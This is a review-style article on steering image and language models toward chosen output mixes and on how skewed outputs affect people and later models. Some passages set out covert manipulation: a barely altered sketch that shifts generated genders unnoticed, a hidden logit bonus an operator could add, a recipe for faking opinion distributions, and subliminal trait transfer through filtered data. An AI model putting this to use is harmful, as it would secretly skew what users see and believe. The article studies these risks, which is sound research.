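For a generator that takes prompts, the method multiplies the similarity between images by the similarity between their prompts. A generated picture of a cat is then influenced mainly by the reference images of cats, even if the reference set also contains dogs in a different style. The user can leave the style out of the prompt, since the reference images supply it.

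The number of examples needed depends partly on sampling error. The reference set is a sample from the distribution the user has in mind, so the attraction it produces contains some error. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues prove that, at any fixed point, the bound on this error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many. The bound does not grow with the number of dimensions, which is why a set of 50 to 100 images, their motivating case, can be enough to be useful.

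They tested how the number of reference images affected the results on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor to the original Stable Diffusion. They used a Fréchet distance like FID, but with features from a different recognition network, DINOv2, so the values are not comparable with those for the faces above. Without guidance the distance was 1,954. Ten reference images lowered it by 8%, more than half the 14% reduction achieved with 200. Fifty images lowered it by 11% and 100 by 13%.

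A 14% reduction is modest. Coverage, the share of reference images with at least one generated image close to them, rose from 11% to 34%, which left about two thirds of the reference set without a close match. PixArt, another text-to-image model, started nearer to its target. Its Fréchet distance fell by 22%, and its coverage rose from 64% to 75%.

The gains were larger for a generator trained only on faces. With 500 photographs of people in sunglasses as the reference set, the Fréchet distance fell by 43%, from 1,221 to 693, and coverage rose from 31% to 79%. With people in reading glasses, the distance fell by 18%. Fine-tuning the model on the same photographs gave worse results than steering in both cases, and for reading glasses the results were worse than the unmodified model's. When examples are scarce, someone who cannot retrain a model may therefore lose very little by steering it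 instead.

In these tests, the scoring was more independent of the steering than in the work of Luan and colleagues, because the steering does not use DINOv2. However, Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues chose the guidance strength by its effect on the Fréchet distance, using separate data. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

However, none of these scores measures the proportion of generated faces with a given attribute. The Fréchet distance and coverage indicate how closely the guided faces resemble the reference faces as a group, but not how many of the people are wearing sunglasses. The direct test of proportions used synthetic data. The base distribution had eight equally common clusters of points, and the reference set came from only two of them, with one far more common than the other. The guided samples moved to those two clusters and closely matched their unequal proportions.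 It is reasonable to guess that guidance would also reproduce, say, a 70/30 mix of ages in the reference photographs, but the image experiments did not test this.

The image targets were also well within the generators' range. The photographs of people in glasses came from the face model's training collection, and SDXL had produced the reference pictures for the style test. In another synthetic test, the target lay outside the region covered by the training data. The method cut the Fréchet distance from 5.52 to 0.60 with ten reference points and to 0.03 with 100. This supports the suggestion from the mean-field theory that a push can take samples where reweighting cannot, although points in a simple mixture are much easier to move than photographs. When the clusters lay far apart, the method closed only about three quarters of the gap even with 100 examples.

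### Changing only the sketch

Meidler and colleagues treat everything after the input as fixed. Their aim is to find the input whose outputs have the desired mix. If $P(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution of outputs for input $x$, $G$ is the target and $D$ is a distance between distributions, they look for

$$x^\star = \arg\min_x D\big(P(Y \mid x),\, G\big)$$

In one experiment, the input was an image of a handwritten digit and the output was an estimate of how far the digit had been rotated. Meidler and colleagues searched for an image that would make every angle equally likely. In 15 attempts, 91% of the results that a separate classifier could identify as digits were zeros, which look much the same at any angle. When they asked for a mix of upright and upside-down orientations, the search returned mostly digits that still look like digits after half a turn, such as 8, 0, 1 and 6. The search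 found these ambiguous inputs even though nobody had told the program which digits were symmetrical.

For portraits, the input was a line drawing of a face. The generator combined SDXL-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only a few denoising steps, with ControlNet, an added network that makes the picture follow a drawing. The weights of both stayed frozen. At each stage of the search, the program generated about 100 portraits from the current drawing and converted them into numerical descriptions with CLIP, the model that represents images and text in a common space. It measured their maximum mean discrepancy from a target set, then altered the drawing slightly to reduce the discrepancy. An image model guided the changes to keep the drawing plausible.

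Meidler and colleagues always started with a drawing of a man and optimised it to produce a chosen percentage of men in the generated portraits. They then generated 2,000 portraits from each finished sketch, using a prompt that did not mention gender. When the target was 50% men, the sketch produced 49.3% (±2.2 percentage points). When the target was 25%, it produced 24.6% (±1.9 points).

They compared the method with two simpler ways of making a sketch. One averaged the text descriptions for a man and a woman in the target proportions, generated a single portrait from the average and extracted its outlines. This gave 41.2% and 20.7% men for the two targets. The other made many random variations of the original sketch and kept the best, which gave 65.1% and 43.0%. The results table doesn't include the unedited sketch, so the full size of the shift is unclear.

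Two more targets were continuous: a range from very feminine to very masculine faces, and an even spread of male ages from 40 to 79. Across all four targets, optimising the sketch reduced the distance from the target set by 31% to 37% compared with the original sketch. Averaging the descriptions reduced it by 11% to 18%, and random variation by 8% to 24%. The optimised sketches also did better for every target on a distance measure that the search had not used.

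These figures mean that about two thirds of the original distance remained. The gender split was almost exact, but the portraits still differed from the target set in other ways that CLIP detects. Editing a sketch may therefore be enough for someone who cares about a single attribute, but not for someone who wants to reproduce a complete reference collection.

The gender figures are also subject to a selection effect. Meidler and colleagues ran the search ten times for each target and reported the run with the lowest distance. For the two gender splits, they also considered how close the male share was to the target when choosing the run. The margins of error reflect random variation among 2,000 portraits, not the effect of choosing the best of ten runs. The random-variation baseline received only as much computing time as a single run, so the comparison somewhat favours the new method. CLIP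 both guided the search and assigned the genders, so the objection to using one model for steering and scoring applies here too.

The edited sketch looks very much like the original. For the balanced target, 91% of the pixels did not change. Most edits slightly shifted existing lines, and the strongest were around the eyes and eyebrows, the mouth and chin, and the outline of the hair. Meidler and colleagues measured how sensitive CLIP's gender score was to each part of the drawing and found that edits tended to be larger where the score was more sensitive, with a moderate correlation of 0.53.

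They admit that they do not know why such small edits have such a large effect. They think a person would not see a clear sign of gender in the changed lines, and they suspect that ControlNet and SDXL are unexpectedly sensitive to such details, which they call "a potential vulnerability in the underlying generative model". This matters for misuse because an input can skew the mix of outputs without stating that aim. A reviewer would find nothing about gender in the prompt and would see an ordinary face in the drawing. The experiment did not test whether an automated check could recognise such a sketch.

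The search is harder than the result may suggest because gender in the portraits is nearly binary. With the generator's random noise held fixed, a tiny edit to the sketch changes the gender of only the few portraits near the dividing line. The estimated effect of an edit on the gender split therefore depends on those few portraits, and Meidler and colleagues note that such estimates are usually near zero and occasionally enormous.

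In small synthetic problems, they dealt with this by trying slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs directly. This approach does not need gradients through the generator, but each step of the search needs two batches of outputs for every number in the input, plus one for the current input. The compressed sketch has 16,384 numbers, so with 100 portraits per batch, one step would take about 3.3 million portraits. They mention that a search could test a few random directions instead, but they did not evaluate this, and they used the direct comparison only for inputs of up to ten numbers.

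A search can also settle on the wrong input. In a one-dimensional example with a known answer, only about one attempt in ten reached the right region, and the others ended at an input whose outputs were merely similar to the target. The search is therefore run several times, and the best result is kept.

Related work in chemistry suggests that the approach also works outside image generation. Zick and Mendels (2026) adjusted the interactions in a simplified model of a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, until a frozen diffusion model generated its shapes with the desired frequencies. When Meidler and colleagues tried that method on nine synthetic problems of their own, it came closer to the target than the best version of their own method on two, tied on one and did worse on six. Both groups reached a chosen mix of outputs by changing only the input, but they used different search procedures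 to find it.

### Access, cost and reuse

For a person who wants to steer a generator, the practical differences between the methods matter at least as much as their precision.

| | Luan and colleagues | Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues | Meidler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | Target shares and an attribute classifier | Reference images | A target set and a starting sketch |
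| Access required | Gradients through the generator and the classifier | Unfinished images at every sampling step | Gradients through the generator and CLIP |
| Extra computing | Roughly 30 to 40 times ordinary generation | About 10% | About 2.5 hours or more per search, then none |
| Images needed together | 20 to 24 for one attribute, 72 for three | A batch, with 10 to 500 reference images | 100 to 120 per step of the search |
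| What can be reused | The classifier | The reference set | The finished sketch |

All three methods require more access than a customer normally gets from a service that returns finished pictures. MMD guidance needs the least access, because it compares compressed images directly without working backward through the network. But it must intervene at every sampling step, which requires control of the sampler. Operators have that control over their own services, as does anyone who runs a downloaded model.

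Optimal control takes extra computing because it works in repeated rounds. Working backward through a denoising step takes two to three times as much computing as the step itself, so each round takes as much as three or four ordinary generations. Luan and colleagues typically used about ten rounds. On their small object pictures, this still took only about a quarter of a second per image on a fast data-centre processor. MMD guidance adds little time. Generating 500 pictures with SDXL on a high-end consumer graphics card took 3,447 seconds with guidance and 3,142 without.

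The sketch method needs a long search up front but adds no computing time when pictures are generated. A search took about two and a half hours on one data-centre graphics card, or roughly twice as long in the mode that makes results exactly repeatable. Ten searches at the faster speed would take about 25 hours, enough time to generate and evaluate about 100,000 portraits at the rate Meidler and colleagues achieved (2,000 in about 30 minutes). For a service that produces millions of pictures, the added computing time per picture would be negligible. The method depends on a generator that works in very few steps. Meidler and colleagues estimate that a search with the standard 30-step version of SDXL would need 372 gigabytes of memory and 66 hours, compared with 43 gigabytes and 4.4 hours for the fast version.

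What can be reused also determines who has to do the steering. Luan and colleagues' pushes work only for one particular set of starting noise, so each new batch needs new ones. Reference images can be reused for any number of batches, and for another model once that model's encoder has compressed them, but someone has to apply the guidance every time. A finished sketch is an ordinary image file, so anyone who feeds it to the same generator gets the skewed mix, even without knowing that someone has altered the sketch.

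Luan and colleagues applied their procedure to both diffusion and flow-matching models, and Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues used theirs on SDXL, PixArt and several smaller generators. These procedures are therefore not tied to one system, but each application involved direct access to the model. For the sketch, the published gender shares come from the same generator that guided the search. If the effect depends on a peculiar sensitivity of that generator, as Meidler and colleagues suspect, another model might respond to the edited lines differently or not at all. Someone could prepare an input on a downloaded model and expect it to shift the mix of images from a hosted service only if the effect transfers between models.

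For common attributes, selecting among finished outputs may be enough. The face generator's unsteered gender split was about 46/54. Someone could turn that into the 20/80 split in the table by generating about one and a half times as many faces as needed and discarding the surplus, which would take a small fraction of the computing that optimal control requires. Optimal control takes less computing than discarding only when the target share for a type of image is about 30 to 40 times the share the model normally produces. MMD guidance adds less computing than either, but its published image results do not yet establish that it can reach a stated share.

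## Experiments with language models

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from a score. Anyone who can change those scores, or the activations that produce them, can steer the text without changing the weights. Researchers have tried both methods and, unlike in the image experiments, some of their targets were undesirable, such as toxic or untruthful text. Most of these researchers measured whether each text had the target property, and only a few checked whether a set of texts matched a prescribed distribution.

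### Adding a bonus to chosen words

The scores are called logits. If $\ell(v)$ is the logit of token $v$, the sampler draws that token with probability

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{\ell(v)}}{\sum_u e^{\ell(u)}}$$

Adding a bonus $\delta$ to one token's logit tilts this distribution, multiplying the token's odds against every token without a bonus by $e^\delta$.

Suppose a model describing a house will write "big" with probability 80% or "substantial" with probability 20%. A bonus of 1.5 for "substantial" multiplies its odds by about 4.5, which raises its probability to 53%. The same bonus would raise it from 1% to only 4% in one sentence, and from 50% to 82% in another. As with the bow ties, the result depends on the starting probability, but here that changes from sentence to sentence.

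*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses such a bonus in a method called SWAI. The method first counts how often each token occurs in texts with and without the desired property. Each token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its odds in the two groups, divided by the standard error so that rare tokens don't get extreme scores. At each step of generation, SWAI takes the 100 most probable next tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the half with the highest scores. The text stays fairly fluent because every favoured token was already among the model's more probable choices.

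The researchers tested the method on two Llama models from Meta, with 8 billion and 1 billion weights. In one task the models rewrote news articles for elementary, intermediate or advanced readers. In another they rewrote requests to be polite, neutral or impolite. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified each text into one of the task's three classes. The table shows how often its label matched the intended class.

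| Task | Model | Prompt only | SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1% | 84.5% |
| Reading level | Llama 3.2 1B | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| Politeness | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Politeness | Llama 3.2 1B | 49.5% | 79.2% |

These gains are large, but the comparison with prompting favours SWAI. Both models were base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so it is unsurprising that instructions alone did little. On politeness, SWAI led an older method, DExperts, by only about eight percentage points, although DExperts needs two additional trained models and SWAI needs none. Three human readers recognised the intended reading level less often than GPT-4o did, in about 71% of the larger model's texts on average.

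In a third test, on toxic language, the judge recognised 38% of the texts that were meant to be toxic, compared with 0.5% for prompting. An and colleagues also deliberately gave the method the wrong score table. When they asked for elementary texts but used the table for advanced ones, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%, because the bonus now favoured advanced text. The main ethical risk they name is that a table that reduces toxicity has a counterpart that increases it. SWAI needs access only to the logits, which anyone running a downloaded model has. An operator also has this access and could add a bonus without telling users, a possibility that *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) examines.

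### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering acts earlier, inside the network. The usual recipe starts with pairs of texts, one with the desired property and one without it, such as answers with and without emojis. The steering vector $v$ is the average activation for the first group minus the average for the second. While the model writes, a program adds the vector to the activations $h$ at one or more layers:

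$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

$\lambda$ sets the steering strength. If it is too small, the answer doesn't change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each failure for the emoji vector: an ordinary definition of machine learning with no emojis, and a definition that turns into an endless row of emojis after a few words.

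They studied the range between the two failures using 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. An answer counted as a success if it addressed the prompt coherently and showed the concept. Between 11% and 23% of the answers succeeded, depending on the model and how the vector was computed. These figures are averages over every strength they tried, including many that were obviously too weak or too strong, so they are a poor guide to how often a well-chosen strength works.

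The results show how much the choice of steering strength matters. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the output from no effect to broken text, while others had a wide usable range. The prompt also made a difference. On two of the models, one method of computing the vector needed strengths about 20 times as large as the other method did. On the third model, that same method needed less than a twentieth of the strength it needed on the first two. Surface features such as emojis and punctuation were, perhaps surprisingly, harder to steer than tone or persona.

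The vector is little help in choosing a steering strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the two groups of activations were and how well steering worked. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, propose adjusting the strength to each input, because a fixed strength either gives too little control or degrades the text. Logit steering has a similar but milder problem. SWAI's accuracy on reading level rose from 65% with a bonus of 1.0 to 85% with 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and 2.5.

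The success of steering depends on how the vector is computed as well as on its strength. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the intervention the same and changed only the texts and token positions from which they computed the vector. They tested three models on targets such as mentioning cats or coffee and writing in a happy tone, and searched for the best layers and strength each time. Averaging the activations over answers that showed the behaviour gave a success rate of 0.20. Taking them from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, just before the model began to answer, gave 0.48. Their explanation is that the useful signal lies more in what the model is about to write than in what it has already written.

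Fan and colleagues reduced the computation needed to search for a steering strength that works. They trained a classifier to predict from an answer's first six tokens whether it would be understeered, successful or oversteered. By trying the most promising strengths first, they reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens.

### How far the difficulty limits misuse

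Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, steered models toward bad behaviour to produce training examples for safety detectors. These detectors flag faulty or harmful answers and need examples of such answers to learn from, but well-behaved models rarely produce them. The researchers steered OLMo-2, an open model, toward four faults: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user), and unfaithfulness to a source document. They replaced the real examples of each fault in a training set with steered ones, trained a detector on the result, and tested it on real answers. For comparison, they trained another detector on examples they had obtained by prompting.

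The best steered data beat the prompted data for three of the four faults, but only 41 of the 136 settings tried did so. Stronger steering produced more of the fault but made the answers less coherent and, in seven of eight combinations of model and fault, less varied as a set. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that steered data is useful only in a narrow range where the steering succeeds and the answers remain coherent and diverse.

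Support for that three-part condition is moderate. Combining the three measures predicted detector quality more consistently than success and coherence alone, but its correlations with detector quality never exceeded 0.49 in the main experiment. For unfaithfulness, the fault with the most winning settings, coherence alone correlated at 0.60 with detector quality, while the best three-part combination correlated at 0.27. The combined measure did better in a smaller test that steered one layer at a time, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.65.

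Deshpande and colleagues infer from the narrow range that reliable misuse through steering is "more constrained than commonly assumed". The inference is reasonable for someone who picks a setting without testing it. For toxicity, none of the 28 settings beat prompting. The larger version of OLMo-2 gave worse results than the smaller one, so a more capable model isn't necessarily easier to steer. Deshpande and colleagues point out that misuse on a hosted service would also have to get past the operator's safeguards.

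Their success criterion, however, has little to do with misuse. It counted a setting as a failure if prompting produced better training data, even when the steered answers showed the fault clearly. For hallucination, the detectors scored at least 0.93 at every strength with three of the four steering methods, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Only two of the 28 settings beat prompting, because the prompted data scored 0.989. A person who wanted such answers could have prompted for them. Also, a text can mislead a reader without being a good training example for a detector.

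A low success rate among settings also matters less to someone who can keep trying. If 30% of settings work, a person choosing at random needs three or four attempts on average to find one, and can then use it as often as they like. They can also discard failed answers, so even a setting that works one time in five gives them usable text. The study kept most of the 14 choices in its pipeline fixed, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that changing one of them, the source of the vector, can more than double the success rate. Deshpande and colleagues concede that a motivated person could run these methods on open models at scale, and that their findings partly reveal which settings work best.

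The evidence shows that activation steering requires tuning and measurement. These requirements will stop casual users more often than people who control a downloaded model and can score its output. The evidence does not establish whether either group could produce a chosen mix of outputs.

### Why a higher average is not a mix

Very different mixes of answers can have the same success rate or average score. For example, on a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer to a survey question is 3 if every answer is 3, but also if half are 1 and half are 5.

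Drawing each text's class at random beforehand, as with the portraits, gives the right mix only if the steering is reliable. Suppose someone wants 90% formal and 10% informal letters, and steering produces the intended style 80% of the time for either style. Only 74% of the letters will be formal, because 18 of every 100 are meant to be formal but come out informal, while two are meant to be informal but come out formal. Even if every letter were meant to be formal, the share could not exceed 80% unless someone discarded the failures. Accuracies like those in the SWAI table may therefore be too low for an uneven target.

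Asking the model itself to vary its answers works badly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may do better, but five other model families also chose certain numbers disproportionately often.

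The reason is the gap between the logits of the two most likely answers, which ranged from 3.75 to more than 16, depending on the target. With a gap of 14, the second answer has odds of less than one in a million, and SWAI's bonus of 1.5 would make no visible difference. A bonus of about 13.2 would produce the 70/30 split, but only for a question with exactly that gap, so anyone who wants a precise mix has to measure the gap each time.

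Instruction tuning makes the problem worse. On five simple targets, the average total variation distance was 0.19 to 0.20 for three base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for their instruction-tuned versions. An unsteered model can thus give a completely one-sided set of answers, so it is hard to tell from a skewed mix alone whether anyone steered it.

Different prompts may get around this. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a string of characters first and base its choice on that string. Its theoretical analysis shows that the mix of choices will be close to the target if the string is long enough and the characters aren't too predictable. Jang and colleagues asked the model to follow a sampling procedure step by step, but this failed because the supposedly random number it produced was far from random.

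### Matching the spread of opinion

Surveys provide a real target distribution. Researchers who use language models as stand-ins for respondents typically describe a person in the prompt, ask for that person's answer, and repeat this for many invented people. Jang and colleagues used 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys and 100 personas that varied in race, sex, age, education, income and party. The average total variation distance from the real answers was 0.46, so nearly half the simulated respondents would have had to change their answer to match the real distribution. When the researchers asked the same persona the same question 50 times, all 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases.

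Asking once for the whole distribution, without personas, reduced the distance to 0.22. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports a similar advantage for stated distributions across 66 countries in the World Values Survey, and *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that asking for the distribution significantly lowered the error. When each persona must answer separately, Jang and colleagues suggest shuffling the answer options and rewording the question between calls, which cut the error by 21%, to about 0.36.

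Most of the remaining 0.22 arises because the model didn't know the target shares. In the survey test, it had to estimate what Americans think. When the prompt stated the target shares, it could repeat them with an error of only 0.03. The image experiments were easier in this respect because Luan and colleagues supplied the target shares. The much smaller distances in those experiments therefore don't show that images are easier to steer than text.

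Other ways of steering opinions bring the mix of answers closer to a survey's, often with side effects. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that changing the language of the prompt moved answers toward those of the intended country in over 82% of 240 comparisons, but this figure doesn't measure how closely the answers matched. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that personas brought the overall shares closer to the survey's but made the answers within each group less varied than those of the unsteered model. For example, if every simulated pensioner gives the most typical pensioner's answer, the overall shares may look more accurate even though the group no longer reflects the range of opinions among pensioners.

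Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, use activation steering to avoid this. They compute a vector for each value of attributes such as education, religion and employment, and add the vectors that fit a simulated person to the activations of a frozen model. They also add a little random noise so that simulated people with the same attributes differ, describe the person in the prompt, and translate the question into a randomly chosen language. On the World Values Survey, the answers were more varied and their distribution had a lower KL divergence from that of the real answers. This is closer to steering a population than anything in the SWAI or OLMo-2 experiments, because the researchers compared the whole distribution of answers with a target.

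Changing a model's weights does not clearly work better. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) fine-tuned Vicuna, a model with 7 billion weights, and reduced the average distance between its answers and the World Values Survey by about a fifth, from 0.098 to 0.078. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

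All these studies try to match real public opinion. Someone who wanted to misrepresent it would have an easier task in one respect, because they would choose the shares instead of having the model estimate them. The model would not have to do the sampling either. GPT-4o perfectly followed an instruction to give one fixed answer, so an ordinary program could draw each answer at random in the chosen proportions and ask the model to write a text that expresses it. With a 70/30 target and 1,000 texts, the share would usually be within three percentage points of 70%, provided that the model complied each time. This is an inference from results on simple answers like "always output 5", and the model may comply less reliably when asked for longer texts on contested subjects.

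## Studies of what skewed output does to people and to later models

Any harm from a chosen mix of outputs comes only later, when the outputs shift people's beliefs or when someone trains another model on them. Researchers have run experiments on both routes to harm, but few of these experiments used a deliberately steered mix.

### Pictures of occupations

The largest image experiment used search results, not a generative model. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, recruited 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished the task. Each person in two of the groups looked up 22 occupations on Google, with one group searching for images and the other for news text. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Participants then rated each occupation on a scale from −1 (women) to 1 (men).

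The image group gave more strongly gendered ratings than either of the other groups, by 0.06 on average. If people used the scale as a gender split, that is roughly the difference between expecting 70% men and 73%. The difference was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 after reading text and −0.62 after looking at images.

Because participants were randomly assigned, the images probably caused the difference. But the experiment compared images with text and didn't control the share of men in either. The images that participants picked were far more gendered than the texts, partly because a text can describe a doctor without mentioning gender, which a photograph usually reveals. Across occupations, the gender balance of the chosen material correlated closely with the ratings (0.79), but existing beliefs could explain some of this, since a person who already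 thinks of fashion models as women will probably pick a picture of a woman. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the share of men among pictures of surgeons rose from 50% to 90%.

Guilbeault and colleagues also looked for a lasting effect, using a reaction-time test of how readily people link men with science and women with the liberal arts. Right after the searches, the image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group, and it was the only group still above the control group three days later. Its score did not differ significantly from the text group's. The researchers call these results "suggestive" because psychologists disagree about the test's reliability and its scores varied more between their studies than the ratings did.

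In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. In each of 100 trials, participants looked at six real faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task.

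In the group that saw the pictures, white men received 32.4% of the choices beforehand and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, their share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The pictures therefore raised white men's share by about seven percentage points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1 to 13), a moderate effect by the usual convention ($d$ = 0.46). The two groups together had only 100 people, but a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result.

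This experiment comes closer to testing a harmful mix of harmless outputs, because each headshot is unremarkable but the set as a whole changed people's answers. However, Stable Diffusion produced the 85% share without anyone steering it. The control group also saw no managers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the shift a balanced set would have produced. Some participants may have guessed the study's purpose, since the questions before and after the pictures were about the same job. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the effect lasted.

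In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, the researchers set the bias themselves. Participants chose character traits for men and women, first alone and then with recommendations that reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or were neutral. Recommendations that reinforced the stereotypes increased stereotyping, and those that challenged them reversed it. The effect was very large, accounting for 60% of the variation that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. But participants could see the recommendations as they chose, so they may have followed the advice without changing their beliefs.

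### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence on the effects of a deliberate slant in text. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Those people were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with it (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*). That figure probably overstates the change in belief, because accepting a suggestion puts the assistant's view on the page even if the writer doesn't share it. The people who had the slanted assistant were also significantly more likely to say that they held the opinion it favoured, which is better evidence that their beliefs changed.

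Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this to other issues, including the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. In a survey after the writing task, people who had used the assistant had shifted toward its position. A second-hand summary from Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

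Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments because users in effect write the slanted view themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, since Scientific American reports that even people who used none of the suggested text shifted. Reading it may be enough. Participants tended not to notice the slant or the change in their own views.

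The researchers told people about the bias before they wrote and, separately, afterwards. Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* quotes the paper as saying that neither message "significantly" reduced the shift. A small reduction could have gone undetected, but an operator could hardly rely on a disclaimer to protect users.

Science News Explores' *Sneaky* describes the researchers as secretly coaching the model to take a side. If they did this with hidden instructions, they steered an unmodified model through its input, and the experiments are evidence that deliberate steering can change people's views. Because the assistant was coached toward one position, the experiments don't cover the subtler case of a service steered to favour that position in, say, 65% of its answers and the opposite one in the rest.

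*The Invisible Editorial Layer* presents a hypothetical case of this kind. An assistant can describe a regulation in terms of either consumer protection or compliance costs. Both descriptions are factually defensible, but a hidden policy makes the assistant use one more often. The paper cites work by Williams-Ceci and colleagues as a reason for concern but reports no experiment on how readers would respond.

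### From the laboratory to scattered exposure

Participants in these experiments see the skewed material in a single session and answer questions within minutes. In daily life, a person might see one generated image of a surgeon this week and another next month, along with news photographs, television dramas and real surgeons.

The steered outputs would have to make up a large enough part of what people see. Suppose that one in ten of the pictures of surgeons a person sees comes from a model steered to show men 90% of the time, and the rest are evenly split. Men would then make up 54% of the total, a far smaller skew than the 85% in the headshot experiment. That 4-point skew is about as large as the one Guilbeault and colleagues found in Google's images of occupations, which overrepresented men by the equivalent of 3.5 percentage points relative to US census figures.

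Dilution is less of a problem with a writing assistant, because the same person may use it every day, often while still working out what to say. This makes the text results easier to generalise than the image results. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports the concern that a single biased model with many users could sway a whole population. That could happen, but an experiment with one writing task is far from enough to establish it.

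The effect can also build up only if it lasts until the next exposure. It does build up within a session. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and after each answer they saw the verdict of an AI system that leaned toward "sad". The correct answer was "sad" for half of the groups. Over 300 trials, the share of "sad" among people's own first answers rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. It is unknown whether the same would happen with days or weeks between exposures, and the three-day result from the search experiment is only a hint that it might.

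Even a lasting change in belief may not change what people do. People picking a face in an experiment have nothing at stake, whereas a recruiter has an applicant's record to look at and a reason to decide well. Stereotypes may still influence the recruiter's decision, but these studies did not measure that.

The published effects are probably too large as well. According to a review cited in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, typical published effects in psychology, correlations of about 0.13 to 0.19, are inflated because striking results are more likely to be published. The true figure may be no higher than 0.10. The headshot result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, so a larger study could well find a smaller effect.

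According to the same paper, small effects can still add up when AI systems have billions of interactions a day. Scale increases the number of people affected, but not the strength or duration of the effect on each person. A brief shift of a few points would matter most in a close decision that many people make at the same time, such as an election.

### Later models can copy a skew, or enlarge it

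A skewed mix can have a lasting effect more directly when a later model is trained on it. If 90% of the surgeon portraits used to train an image generator show men, the generator will tend to draw mostly men when asked for surgeons. This can happen whichever model produced the portraits, and it requires no hidden signal.

A later model may also exaggerate the skew. In a separate group of 50 people who judged the faces without any AI, 53% of the answers were "sad". Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on those answers, and it labelled 65% of new groups of faces as sad. When they used correct labels with a 3% skew added, the classifier reproduced the 3%. When they used random labels with the same skew, it answered "sad" every time, because it had nothing else to learn from and could do no better than always give the slightly more common answer. The result shows a risk of training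 on noisy data, but an image generator that samples its outputs might not behave this way.

A developer who suspects a gender skew in training portraits can count the men and women and correct the balance, but this does not work when nobody can see the trait in the data.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. The student developed a preference for owls. Fine-tuning changes the student's weights, but the teacher's can stay frozen throughout.

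The preference passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between the two.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on activation steering. An instruction to love cats shifts the model's activations in a roughly constant direction, much as a steering vector does. This shift makes the model talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it chooses. A student with the same internal layout can predict those numbers better by learning the same shift, and it picks up the love of cats as a result. The same direction would mean something else in a different model.

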